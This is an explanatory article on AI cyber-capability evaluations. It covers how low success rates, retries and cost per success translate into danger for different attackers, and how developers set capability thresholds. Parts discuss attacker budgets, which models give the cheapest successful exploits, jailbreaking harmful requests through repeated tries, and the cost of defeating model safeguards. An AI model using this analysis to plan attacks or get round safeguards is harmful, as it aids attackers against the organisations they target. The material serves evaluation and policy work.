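# What Low Success Rates Mean to Different Attackers, and How to Set Dangerous Capability Thresholds

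## Success rates and capability thresholds

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies and outside testing firms run these evaluations, and the AI companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The result is usually a success rate, p, which is the share of attempts in which the model completes the task. Rates near 100 percent are easy to interpret, but low rates are harder because their meaning depends on who is using the model and for what.

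Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts to break into a simulated company network, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average, or $1,000, for each success. How dangerous this makes the model depends on the attacker. A hobbyist may decide that $1,000 is too much for a break-in that earns nothing. A criminal group that expects tens of thousands of dollars from a victim would see it as a minor business expense. A state spy service could easily afford it, but 49 failures against one closely watched ministry would probably give the operation away. A person who can try only once, such as an employee whose network access ends tonight, has a 2 percent chance of success however much money they have.

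Real results can look much like this one. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, gives two results for a leading model. On a task about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a task that involved moving through a network and exploiting an already disclosed flaw, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes and calls the result expected cost per success. The company argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as "practically solved". That seems right for an attacker who can retry freely but too strong for the spy service, and Irregular makes an exception for operations in which a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

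### How an evaluation produces a rate

An evaluation starts with a task whose completion a tester can check. Many cyber tests borrow from capture-the-flag contests, hacking competitions in which players find and submit a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Researchers began with multiple-choice questions and moved on to competition challenges, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, and some tests now place the model in realistic attack scenarios.

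The model works through a harness, the software that carries its commands to a computer and returns the output. It takes a step, reads the result and takes another, until it completes the task or reaches a limit. That whole sequence is one attempt, or run. Testers set the limit in steps or in money. Irregular allowed 100 steps on its cryptographic task and 1,000 on its network task, which partly explains why a run of the network task cost ten times as much. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of AI agents for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), capped spending at $0.75 per challenge.

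A model that needs 150 steps to finish a task will score zero under a 100-step limit, however many times the tester repeats the test, but an attacker can let the model continue past that limit. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to base the cutoff on what a realistic attacker could spend, and to report how much they themselves spent before declaring a task unsolved. A failure after $10,000 of model usage is much better evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

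Language models produce different outputs each time, so testers run the same task repeatedly and report the share of attempts that succeed, called the success rate. Testers usually score each attempt as a pass or a fail. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model can get 90 percent of a procedure right, fail at the last step and still score zero. That score is fair if the worry is a model acting alone, but poor if a human attacker could supply the last step, because the model may then provide considerable uplift, meaning a gain over what the attacker could do without it.

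The success rate also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Better tools or instructions can turn failures into successes without any change to the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, testers use the best harness available and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI still regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in use.

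### One try and many tries

Two measures recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the success rate on one try, which for a single task is p. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries.

If the tries are independent and p stays the same, pass@k follows from pass@1. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. Whatever remains is the chance that at least one succeeds:

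pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2 percent, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries, 64 percent in fifty, 87 percent in a hundred and 98 percent in two hundred. Success takes fifty tries on average, but more than a third of attackers who make fifty tries will still have nothing. The $1,000 in the opening example is an average price, and an unlucky attacker will pay a good deal more.

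*COGNITION* (2025), a study of AI models that solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots), applies the same reasoning. It estimates p from single tries, then calculates the chance of a solution within k tries and the average cost of a solution. It limits the formula to non-adaptive retries, in which the attacker learns nothing from one try to the next. In a separate experiment, the solver can review its earlier reasoning and rejected answers before trying again. The formula underestimates the chance of success if this review raises p over successive tries, and overestimates it by a wide margin if the model makes the same mistake every time.

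A single success rate for a whole set of tasks can also mislead, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. If a model has an overall rate of 2 percent on 50 tasks, it might solve one task every time and the other 49 never. After fifty passes through the set, it will still have solved only that one task, so pass@50 is 2 percent. But if the model has a 2 percent chance on every task, it should solve about 32 of the 50 in fifty passes. *Baselines Before Architecture* uses pass@k in this set-wide sense, as the number of its 104 challenges that an agent solves in any of k passes, so readers have to check which version a study uses.

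*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of harmless office work in banking, shows how the ranking of models depends on how success is counted. Each model attempted 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, xAI's Grok led by completing 80 percent of the tasks at least once, followed by Google's Gemini with 76 percent, while Anthropic's Opus came last with 68 percent. But Opus led in the share of tasks completed on all eight attempts, with 24 percent, against 4 percent for Grok and none for Gemini. A bank that needs dependable work should look at the share completed on all eight attempts, while an attacker who needs to succeed only once would care more about the share completed at least once.

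### From a rate to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Gekker and colleagues describe how to derive one. The evaluator first establishes what decision the test will inform, then who might do what harm (the threat model), then which ability that person lacks, and finally how much of that ability is too much. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about insiders, developers who already work at such sites. They don't need to break in from outside, so the ability that matters is spreading from one machine to the next inside the network. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a model whose code spreads through the network and does damage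 10 percent of the time.

Gekker and colleagues want any threshold to be convenient to measure, to correspond closely to the threat, and to be clear enough that experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it. A number like 10 percent is clear, but it corresponds less closely to the threat because it is a working assumption for the example. One could defend a higher figure, because an insider caught after one failure gets no second try, or a lower one, because the damage from a wrecked power station far exceeds the cost of a few dozen attempts. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that whether success on 5 percent of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model, and the same must hold for their own 10 percent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker and the estimated impact.

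Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* also uses 10 percent as an example cutoff. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate at each level and find the difficulty at which the curve falls through the cutoff. That difficulty is the model's capability level, which they compare with the threat model. This is a sensible way to get one number from many tests. But if every task at some level of difficulty gave results like the $224 and $965 ones above, the model would fall short of that level at a 10 percent cutoff, even though Irregular's other article describes such tasks as practically solved. The two articles don't contradict each other, because Irregular leaves the choice of cutoff open, though the capability level can depend heavily on that choice and people tend to pick a number because it is round.

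The large developers define their thresholds in words. OpenAI, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding previously unknown flaws and building working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The definition doesn't specify how often the model must succeed or at what price.

Test scores are evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that signal that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study such as testing by human experts. The panel weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were,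 and makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

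Crossing a threshold brings obligations but does not necessarily keep a model off the market. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given early results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By August 18 it had also slowed its training of new models, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes partly to Astra and partly to a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model had crossed the threshold,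 25 days after the threshold had begun to affect the company's conduct. Two days later the company released Astra with added protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Astra was an easy case in one respect. It scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests building attacks from known flaws, and in the expert assessments it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The panel would have had more trouble with a model that managed this once in fifty attempts, because that model could also be said to have the capability.

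### What a 2 percent rate is worth

The value of a low success rate to an attacker depends largely on the attacker's budget, the number of targets, how the payoffs are distributed, and the consequences of failure. These factors vary less within an actor class (a group of possible attackers with similar money, skill, aims and tolerance of failure) than between classes.

Money is the simplest difference between attackers. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker with $2,000 can afford 100 attempts and has a 13 percent chance of spending it all without a success. An attacker with $200,000 can afford 10,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once. The value of a success also matters. If each success is worth $5,000 and the attempts are the only expense, the break-even success rate is 0.4 percent, one-fifth of the model's rate.

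A high target count, meaning the number of separate victims or systems an attacker can try, can replace retries. A criminal who doesn't care which attempts succeed can try 5,000 small firms once each for $100,000 and expect about 100 successes, if the 2 percent success rate holds for real firms. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry has a target count of one, so cannot replace retries this way.

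Payoffs are often uneven, which can make the average a poor guide to what an attacker will earn. If 999 in 1,000 successes bring in $200 and one brings in $5 million, the average success is worth about $5,200, well above the $1,000 it costs. Yet an attacker who stops after twenty successes will most likely have lost money on each one. Only a large operation can count on getting a $5 million success. The damage to society can be just as uneven, and it may not match what the attacker earns.

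Failure cost is the harm a failed attempt does to the attacker beyond the price of the attempt, such as detection, arrest or loss of access. The 2 percent model fails 49 times for each success on average. If each failure also uses up $1,000 worth of stolen passwords or rented servers, the average cost of a success rises from $1,000 to $50,000. If the first failure ends the operation because the defenders notice and close the way in, only pass@1 matters to the attacker.

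## Cost per success and what different actors can afford

If an attempt costs c dollars on average and succeeds with probability p, then:

expected cost per success = c / p

Halving the cost of a run helps an attacker as much as doubling the success rate. Irregular gives the example of a new model whose only advantage over the old one is that it costs a hundredth as much. With the same success rate, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000.

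On December 18, 2025, Irregular published its argument for measuring cost per success. According to Irregular, a language model may have a skill but show it in only one run out of sixty, whereas a person who repeatedly fails the same exam probably lacks the skill. The main obstacle for an attacker using such a model is the price of sixty runs. Irregular still treats a score of zero as a likely limit on what the model can do, but it wants evaluators to compare any score above zero with the cost of an attempt and the attacker's budget before they call it low.

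The argument applies to attackers whose main obstacle is money. Irregular has in mind groups with limited resources that attack many systems, can retry after a failure and have little to fear from getting caught. Skilled groups with large budgets could already break into chosen targets before these models existed, so cheap attempts change less for them. Irregular's larger worry is about an assumption behind most defences, which its *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". The assumption is that sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets attackers can reach. That looks weak if an attack costs $100, or even $1,000.

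### What the average contains

Including failed runs, the average cost per success was $224 in Irregular's cryptographic task and $965 in its network task. The successful runs alone cost an average of $2.87 and $7.15, respectively. The average across all runs in the network task was $40.18. Successful runs cost less because a model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue until it hits the limit.

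These figures imply that a failed run of the network task cost about $41.60. An attacker needs 24 runs per success on average, so it pays about $958 for the 23 failures and $7 for the successful run.

Since failed runs account for nearly all of the cost, the cost per success depends heavily on when an attacker gives up on a run. Suppose that every successful run of the network task finished for under $15. An attacker who abandoned each run at $15 would keep all the successes and pay at most $360 for each, well under half of Irregular's figure. On a task that takes a long run to solve, the same cutoff would stop runs before they succeeded. Evaluators could publish the cost of each successful run so that readers could find the cheapest cutoff. Irregular gives only the average and doesn't report the number of runs. One success in 24 would produce a rate of almost exactly 4.16 percent, so the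 $965 figure may be based on very few successes.

### From an average to a budget

If attempts are independent, spending $224 on the cryptographic task, the average cost per success, gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A 50 percent chance takes 41 runs ($156), and a 90 percent chance takes 135 runs ($514). For the network task, a 50 percent chance takes 17 runs ($683), and a 90 percent chance takes 55 runs ($2,210).

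There is a shortcut when p is small and the budget covers many attempts. To have a chance q of at least one success, an attacker needs about:

budget = (c / p) × ln(1 / (1 − q))

The cost of a given chance of at least one success is roughly the average cost per success multiplied by a logarithm, which is 0.7 for an even chance, 2.3 for a 90 percent chance and 4.6 for a 99 percent chance. If a success costs $224 on average, a 99 percent chance costs about $1,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing the success rate or the price of a run.

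Luck matters less to a large operation. An attacker who wants one success on the cryptographic task might pay $4 or $1,000. A hundred successes would cost $22,400 on average, and usually within about 20 percent of that, because good and bad luck even out over nearly 6,000 runs. The average cost per success is therefore more useful for estimating the costs of a criminal business than those of an individual with a few hundred dollars, who could pay far more or less than the average.

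### Low rates in real searches

Irregular's tasks have known solutions, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for searches in real software, where nobody knew beforehand what there was to find. Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, which at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search cost under $20,000, or up to about $20 a run. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

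The success rate of this search depends on what counts as a success. If only the 27-year-old flaw counts, the rate is one in a thousand and the success cost nearly $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 and all of them count, the rate is about 4 percent and each cost about $500. A defender who wants to fix everything would use the $500 figure. An attacker who wants to crash machines would use the $20,000 figure, and an attacker who wants to take control of them may have gained nothing.

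The researchers also pointed different runs at different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws, so the thousand runs were not repeated tries at one task. Another thousand runs on the same files might find much less. The rate of one in a thousand therefore applies to this particular search and should not be treated as a fixed p for OpenBSD.

Other searches found flaws but did not always produce working attacks. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. One was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. The model failed to build a working attack from any of them, so no cost per success can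 be calculated for remote attacks. It did build attacks that give an ordinary user of a machine full control over it.

A search also has to pay for checking. Automatic tools can confirm many memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet met a false positive among those. They had no equally reliable check for mistakes in a program's logic, and such reports can take an expert's time. If a fraction f of runs produces a report and each report costs v to check, the cost per success becomes:

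(c + f × v) / p

If a search costs $20 a run, 5 percent of runs produce a report, and one report in five is real, then p is 1 percent and the model costs $2,000 per success. Paying an expert $500 to check each of the five reports raises the total to $4,500. One real report in five is a realistic figure for difficult code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that a Mythos Preview search of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, produced one minor flaw and four false positives.

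Epoch AI also notes that a surge in discoveries doesn't show that discoveries have become cheaper. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, after Mythos Preview came out. But Anthropic was funding up to $100 million of usage for its partners at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It gives the model more credit for producing fewer false positives, which saves human labour.

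Suppose a search costs $20 per run, its true success rate is one in a thousand, and runs are independent. The table shows the chance of at least one success at different budgets, for this search and for Irregular's two tasks.

| Budget | Cryptographic task (1.7%, $3.81 a run) | Network task (4.16%, $40.18 a run) | Search (0.1%, $20 a run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 36% | 8% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 99% | 64% | 5% |
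| $20,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| $100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A hobbyist with $100 has a fair chance of success at the cryptographic task but almost none in the search. A criminal group that spends $20,000 on the search has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. A state agency could spend $100,000 on each of fifty programs for a total of $5 million. In *Failure got cheap*, a blog post on the economics of these attacks, lucavauda observes that at $20 an attempt, the number of attempts becomes a budget item. That is true for the agency and the criminal group, but the hobbyist can afford only five attempts.

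### How the cost moved in 2026

Published costs per success for late 2025 are low. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gives averages that Irregular measured on short, well-defined challenges, which were $3.70 for simulated network attacks, $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, and $12.90 for avoiding detection. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.2 cost as much to use as GPT-5.

Those averages cover only the challenges that the model solved. An unsolved challenge has no cost per success, so the average leaves it out, however much the evaluator spent on it. A more capable model can therefore look more expensive. If the next model solves all the same challenges at the same cost, and also solves a hard one for $900, its average goes up. A fair comparison between two models has to use only the challenges that both solved, or report the total spent on the whole set.

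Irregular's assessments of later OpenAI models describe how cost per success changed but give no dollar figures. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

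The cost per success probably fell again with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies bill) for both. Like the $7.15 figure for the network task, this comparison leaves out failed runs, but Astra also failed less often. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the average run cost the same for both models, Astra's cost per solved challenge would be about 60 percent lower.

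If a newer model costs more per token, the higher price offsets some of this saving from using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model receives a known software flaw and must build a working attack on it, Astra succeeded on 42.4 percent of tasks, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens.

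ExploitGym also provides the best dollar figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a harness for two of them, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and calculated how many successes $1,000 would buy. The last column of the table inverts their figures to give the cost per success. The row for GPT-5.6 Sol applies the same calculation to its results and its cost of about $147 a task.

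| Model | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Successes per $1,000 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $4.80 | 79 of 225 | 18.94 | $53 |
| GLM-5.3 | $20.91 | 157 of 485 | 8.64 | $116 |
| GPT-5.5 | $35.43 | 129 of 869 | 4.19 | $239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $147 | 293 of 869 | about 2.3 | about $436 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks but had the highest cost per success, while the older open-weight model had the lowest. A stronger model can have a higher cost per success because its attempts at hard tasks cost more, including attempts at tasks it never solves. The cheap model is the better choice for an attacker who can use any of several hundred flaws, but it is useless to one who needs a particular flaw that only the expensive model can exploit.

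Experts on the team chose which tasks to run with the GLM models, and those tasks may have been easier than the rest. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues counted every task they didn't run as a failure at the average price. On the tasks they did run, GLM-5.2 cost about $14 per success and GLM-5.3 about $65. Each model's true cost per success on the whole benchmark could lie between this figure and the adjusted one, or above the adjusted one if the remaining tasks use up more money before failing. The GLM runs also had eight hours per task, compared with six for the public results.

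ExploitGym counts an attack only if it uses the flaw that the benchmark supplied, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. GLM-5.2 broke into 31 further targets through some other flaw, and counting those would lower its cost per success on the tasks it attempted from $14 to about $10. Other models also succeeded more often when any flaw counted. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks through the intended flaw and on 226 through any flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6 the numbers were 15 and 36, so the strict scoring excluded more than half of its successes.

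### Why the evaluator's bill is not the attacker's

Evaluators measure cost per success with a particular harness, at today's prices, and usually with the model's safeguards switched off. Few attackers will work under the same conditions. Irregular expects skilled groups to pay less per success once they have invested in their own tools, and novices who cannot reproduce the evaluator's harness to pay more.

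The GLM experiments suggest how large this difference is. With Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks. With the specialised harness, it solved 79 after trying only 225. In a separate experiment on 40 tasks, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the harness one at a time. Without the harness's expert-written security knowledge, GLM-5.3 solved 24 tasks instead of 30, and the cost rose by 85 percent. If that cost is an average over all 40 tasks, the cost per success more than doubled, from about $11.50 to $26.50. Cheng and colleagues give a starker example from ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on a browser component. Apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on its public scoreboard had reached the highest level, and it used a proprietary harness.

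Building such tools costs money before the first attempt. So does finding a way round a model's safeguards. If these fixed costs come to F and the attacker goes on to achieve n successes, the average cost becomes:

cost per success = F / n + c / p

Suppose F is $50,000 and c / p is $224, as in the cryptographic task. A group that stops after ten successes has paid $5,224 for each, while one that reaches a thousand has paid $274. The fixed cost therefore deters small operators far more than large ones. Better tools can also be worth buying only at scale. Spending $20,000 to halve the $224 cost pays for itself after about 180 successes, which a criminal business can easily reach but is far more than most individuals will ever want.

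Safeguards mostly add to F. Evaluators tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. According to OpenAI, the public version of Astra refused requests to build proof-of-concept attacks at launch, so an attacker couldn't simply buy the performance recorded in the tests. The amount a safeguard adds varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. An attacker who finds a workaround can reuse it until the company fixes the flaw or closes the account, and then has to pay again.

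Open-weight models avoid much of this cost because, as lucavauda notes, attackers who run a model on their own machine don't face a company's filter. This makes the GLM figures more relevant to many attackers than the better results of models they can't freely use. Attackers must still pay for computing power, and the $53 and $116 figures are based on the model providers' published prices, so they only approximate the cost of running the model privately.

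Sources disagree about how far newer models have closed the gap between novices and experts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working attack by morning. An unnamed person in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) argues that the model finds more with a weaker prompt and so lowers the barrier to entry. Irregular thought the improvement in GPT-5.5 mattered most for novices and moderately skilled operators. By contrast, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models, check their output and use it.

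Both views can be right, because a novice may gain the most compared with what they could do before while an expert still gets more for each dollar. The Anthropic engineers were also unusual novices, since they had a model the public couldn't use and colleagues who build harnesses for a living. Their experience is good evidence that an attacker no longer needs security training for some tasks, but weak evidence about what the same result would cost an outsider working alone.

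Costs also change over time. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts so that others can recalculate the cost. It also wants evaluators to leave a margin for attackers who have better tools than those used in the test. No single margin will suit every attacker, because a skilled group next year may pay a tenth of the measured cost, while a novice facing good safeguards today may pay many times more.

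### Pricing a whole attack

Finding or exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes judging models by how much they reduce the cost of the whole attack. It argues that expensive stages have long kept less skilled attackers out, and that the main danger from AI in this field is a sudden fall in the cost of those stages, which it calls "cost collapse".

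Rodriguez and colleagues use a basket of typical attacks, such as phishing or stealing data from a website, much as economists use a basket of typical goods to measure inflation. They chose the attacks using more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. Each attack is divided into stages, from scouting the target to achieving the final aim. Analysts then look for bottlenecks, the stages where human attackers usually struggle. They describe the cost of each stage by how long it takes, how much labour and specialised knowledge it requires, and how hard it is to repeat across many targets.

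Evaluators then design tests for the bottlenecks and compare attackers' performance with and without the model. They can measure the time to finish a stage, the success rate and the skill a user still needs. They combine the results into a "cost differential score", which may give more weight to common or especially damaging attacks. A high score means the model could greatly change the cost of attacks.

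An evaluation that measures only the cost of building an exploit can overstate how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack costs $70,000, of which $50,000 goes on building an exploit and $20,000 on everything else. If a model cuts the cost of the exploit to $500, that stage becomes 99 percent cheaper, but the whole attack still costs $20,500, a fall of 71 percent. Even a free exploit would save only another $500.

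The comparison with unaided attackers is the most useful part of the proposal, because cost per success alone doesn't measure uplift. A $965 break-in is a large change for an attacker who previously had to spend $20,000, but no change for one who could already do the job for $900 with a freely available tool. The comparison is also the hardest part to carry out, because it requires estimates of what each stage costs human attackers of different skill. The proposal's accompanying benchmark scores models by the share of attempts that succeed at each level of difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, succeeded in 16 percent of 1,270 attempts. Converting such rates into a cost differential requires human baselines and prices for every stage.

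Later results suggest that costs have fallen unevenly across the stages of an attack. On Irregular's short challenges, the average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with Astra. The rate for avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues had singled out as neglected in evaluations, rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

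## When repeated attempts add up

The budgets in the previous section assume that every run of a task has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for Irregular's cryptographic task, because the 1.7 percent rate comes from repeated runs of one task. But many published rates are averages over a set of tasks, and an attacker cannot tell from such an average how much a second try at the same target would help.

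An average success rate of 2 percent can come from two extremes. Model A has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task, while model B solves 2 percent of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. If each model tries one randomly chosen task 100 times, model A has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while model B's chance is still 2 percent.

For an attacker with one target, this difference determines whether repeated attempts help. If each try costs $20 and failures have no other consequences, a spy who wants one ministry's files can spend $2,000 on model A and will probably get them. With model B, the spy has a 2 percent chance of success whether they spend $20 or $200,000.

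A criminal who tries 5,000 firms once each can expect about 100 successes with either model. If the firms are a random sample, the total also varies by the same amount with both models, usually falling between 80 and 120. The results differ only if the criminal tries the remaining 4,900 firms again, which brings about 98 more successes with model A and none with model B.

Real attacks can resemble either model. If an attack relies on an old flaw, firms that never installed the fix are vulnerable on every attempt and the rest on none, as in model B. A long puzzle that the AI solves only when it happens to start with the right approach is more like model A. Most sets of tasks probably fall somewhere between the two.

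*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation as a measure of where a set of tasks falls. This is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The table below adds two cases in between, where the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and still average 2 percent. The last four columns give the chance of at least one success on a randomly chosen task.

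| Success rates across tasks | Intraclass correlation | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task (model A) | 0 | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate spread (half the tasks below 1.4%) | 0.02 | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Wide spread (half the tasks below 1 in 7,500) | 0.17 | 2% | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| 100% on a few tasks, 0% on the rest (model B) | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

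An intraclass correlation of 0.17 cuts the chance of at least one success in 100 tries from 87 percent to 27 percent, though a tester might think a value that low means success is mostly luck and retries will work. With the moderate spread, the chance of success is nearly the same as in model A at ten tries but 20 percentage points lower at a hundred, so a test that stops at ten tries would barely show this gap.

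### How success grows with the number of tries

Much of the evidence on large numbers of tries comes from research on mathematics and programming. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 tries at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solved at least once. The models were weak by today's standards. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one try each and 56 percent with 250. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of competitive programming problems with one try each and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

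The Gemma result falls between the two extremes. If the model had a 0.02 percent chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86 percent of them with 10,000 tries at each. If it always solved a few problems and never the rest, coverage would have stayed at 0.02 percent. Actual coverage was about 350 times the lower prediction and one-twelfth of the higher one. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, rose from 0.27 percent to 57 percent on mathematics problems, but it would have solved nearly all of them if it had the same chance on each. Retrying helped both models, but far less than the pass@k formula would predict from their average success rates.

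Retrying did not always help. All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems even after 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training data contained little code.

Coverage often rose by a similar number of percentage points each time the number of tries grew tenfold. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but different starting points, so a weaker model needed a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's tries to match it. Several tries with a weaker model can still cost less than one try with a stronger model. Five tries per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the SWE-bench bugs for $10.80 in total, while a single try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51. An attacker without access to the best model may be able to make up some of the difference by making more tries.

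*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why success rises so slowly with repeated tries. If each try at a problem has probability p of success, each further try multiplies the chance that all have failed by 1 − p, so that chance should fall exponentially. Averaged over many problems, failure falls much more slowly. It often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries shrinks the unsolved share by roughly the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get leading models to answer (jailbreaking). On each problem or request, failure did fall exponentially.

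The average falls slowly because some tasks have tiny success rates. The first hundred tries deal with most of the easy tasks, and what remains is a harder set on which the next hundred achieve less. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the shape of the distribution near zero determines the rate of improvement. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is close to zero, then for a large number of tries k:

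share of tasks still unsolved ∝ k^(−b)

In the wide-spread row of the table, b is 0.1, so ten times as many tries leave about four-fifths of the unsolved tasks unsolved. With the moderate spread, b is 1, and ten times as many tries eventually leave only one-tenth unsolved. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception to the power law, but it is consistent with the explanation. The researchers got it to answer every harmful request within their budget, so it had no group of very hard requests, and its average rose faster than any power law.

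This also helps an attacker with one target decide when to stop. With model A, the chance of success is the same after a hundred failures as on the first try. With the moderate spread, 50 failures lower the estimated chance of the next try from 2 percent to 1 percent, because they make it more likely that the target is one of the hard ones. With the wide spread, 45 failures lower it to 0.2 percent. A criminal would move on to another firm long before then. The spy has only the one ministry, and can either keep trying at worsening odds or give up.

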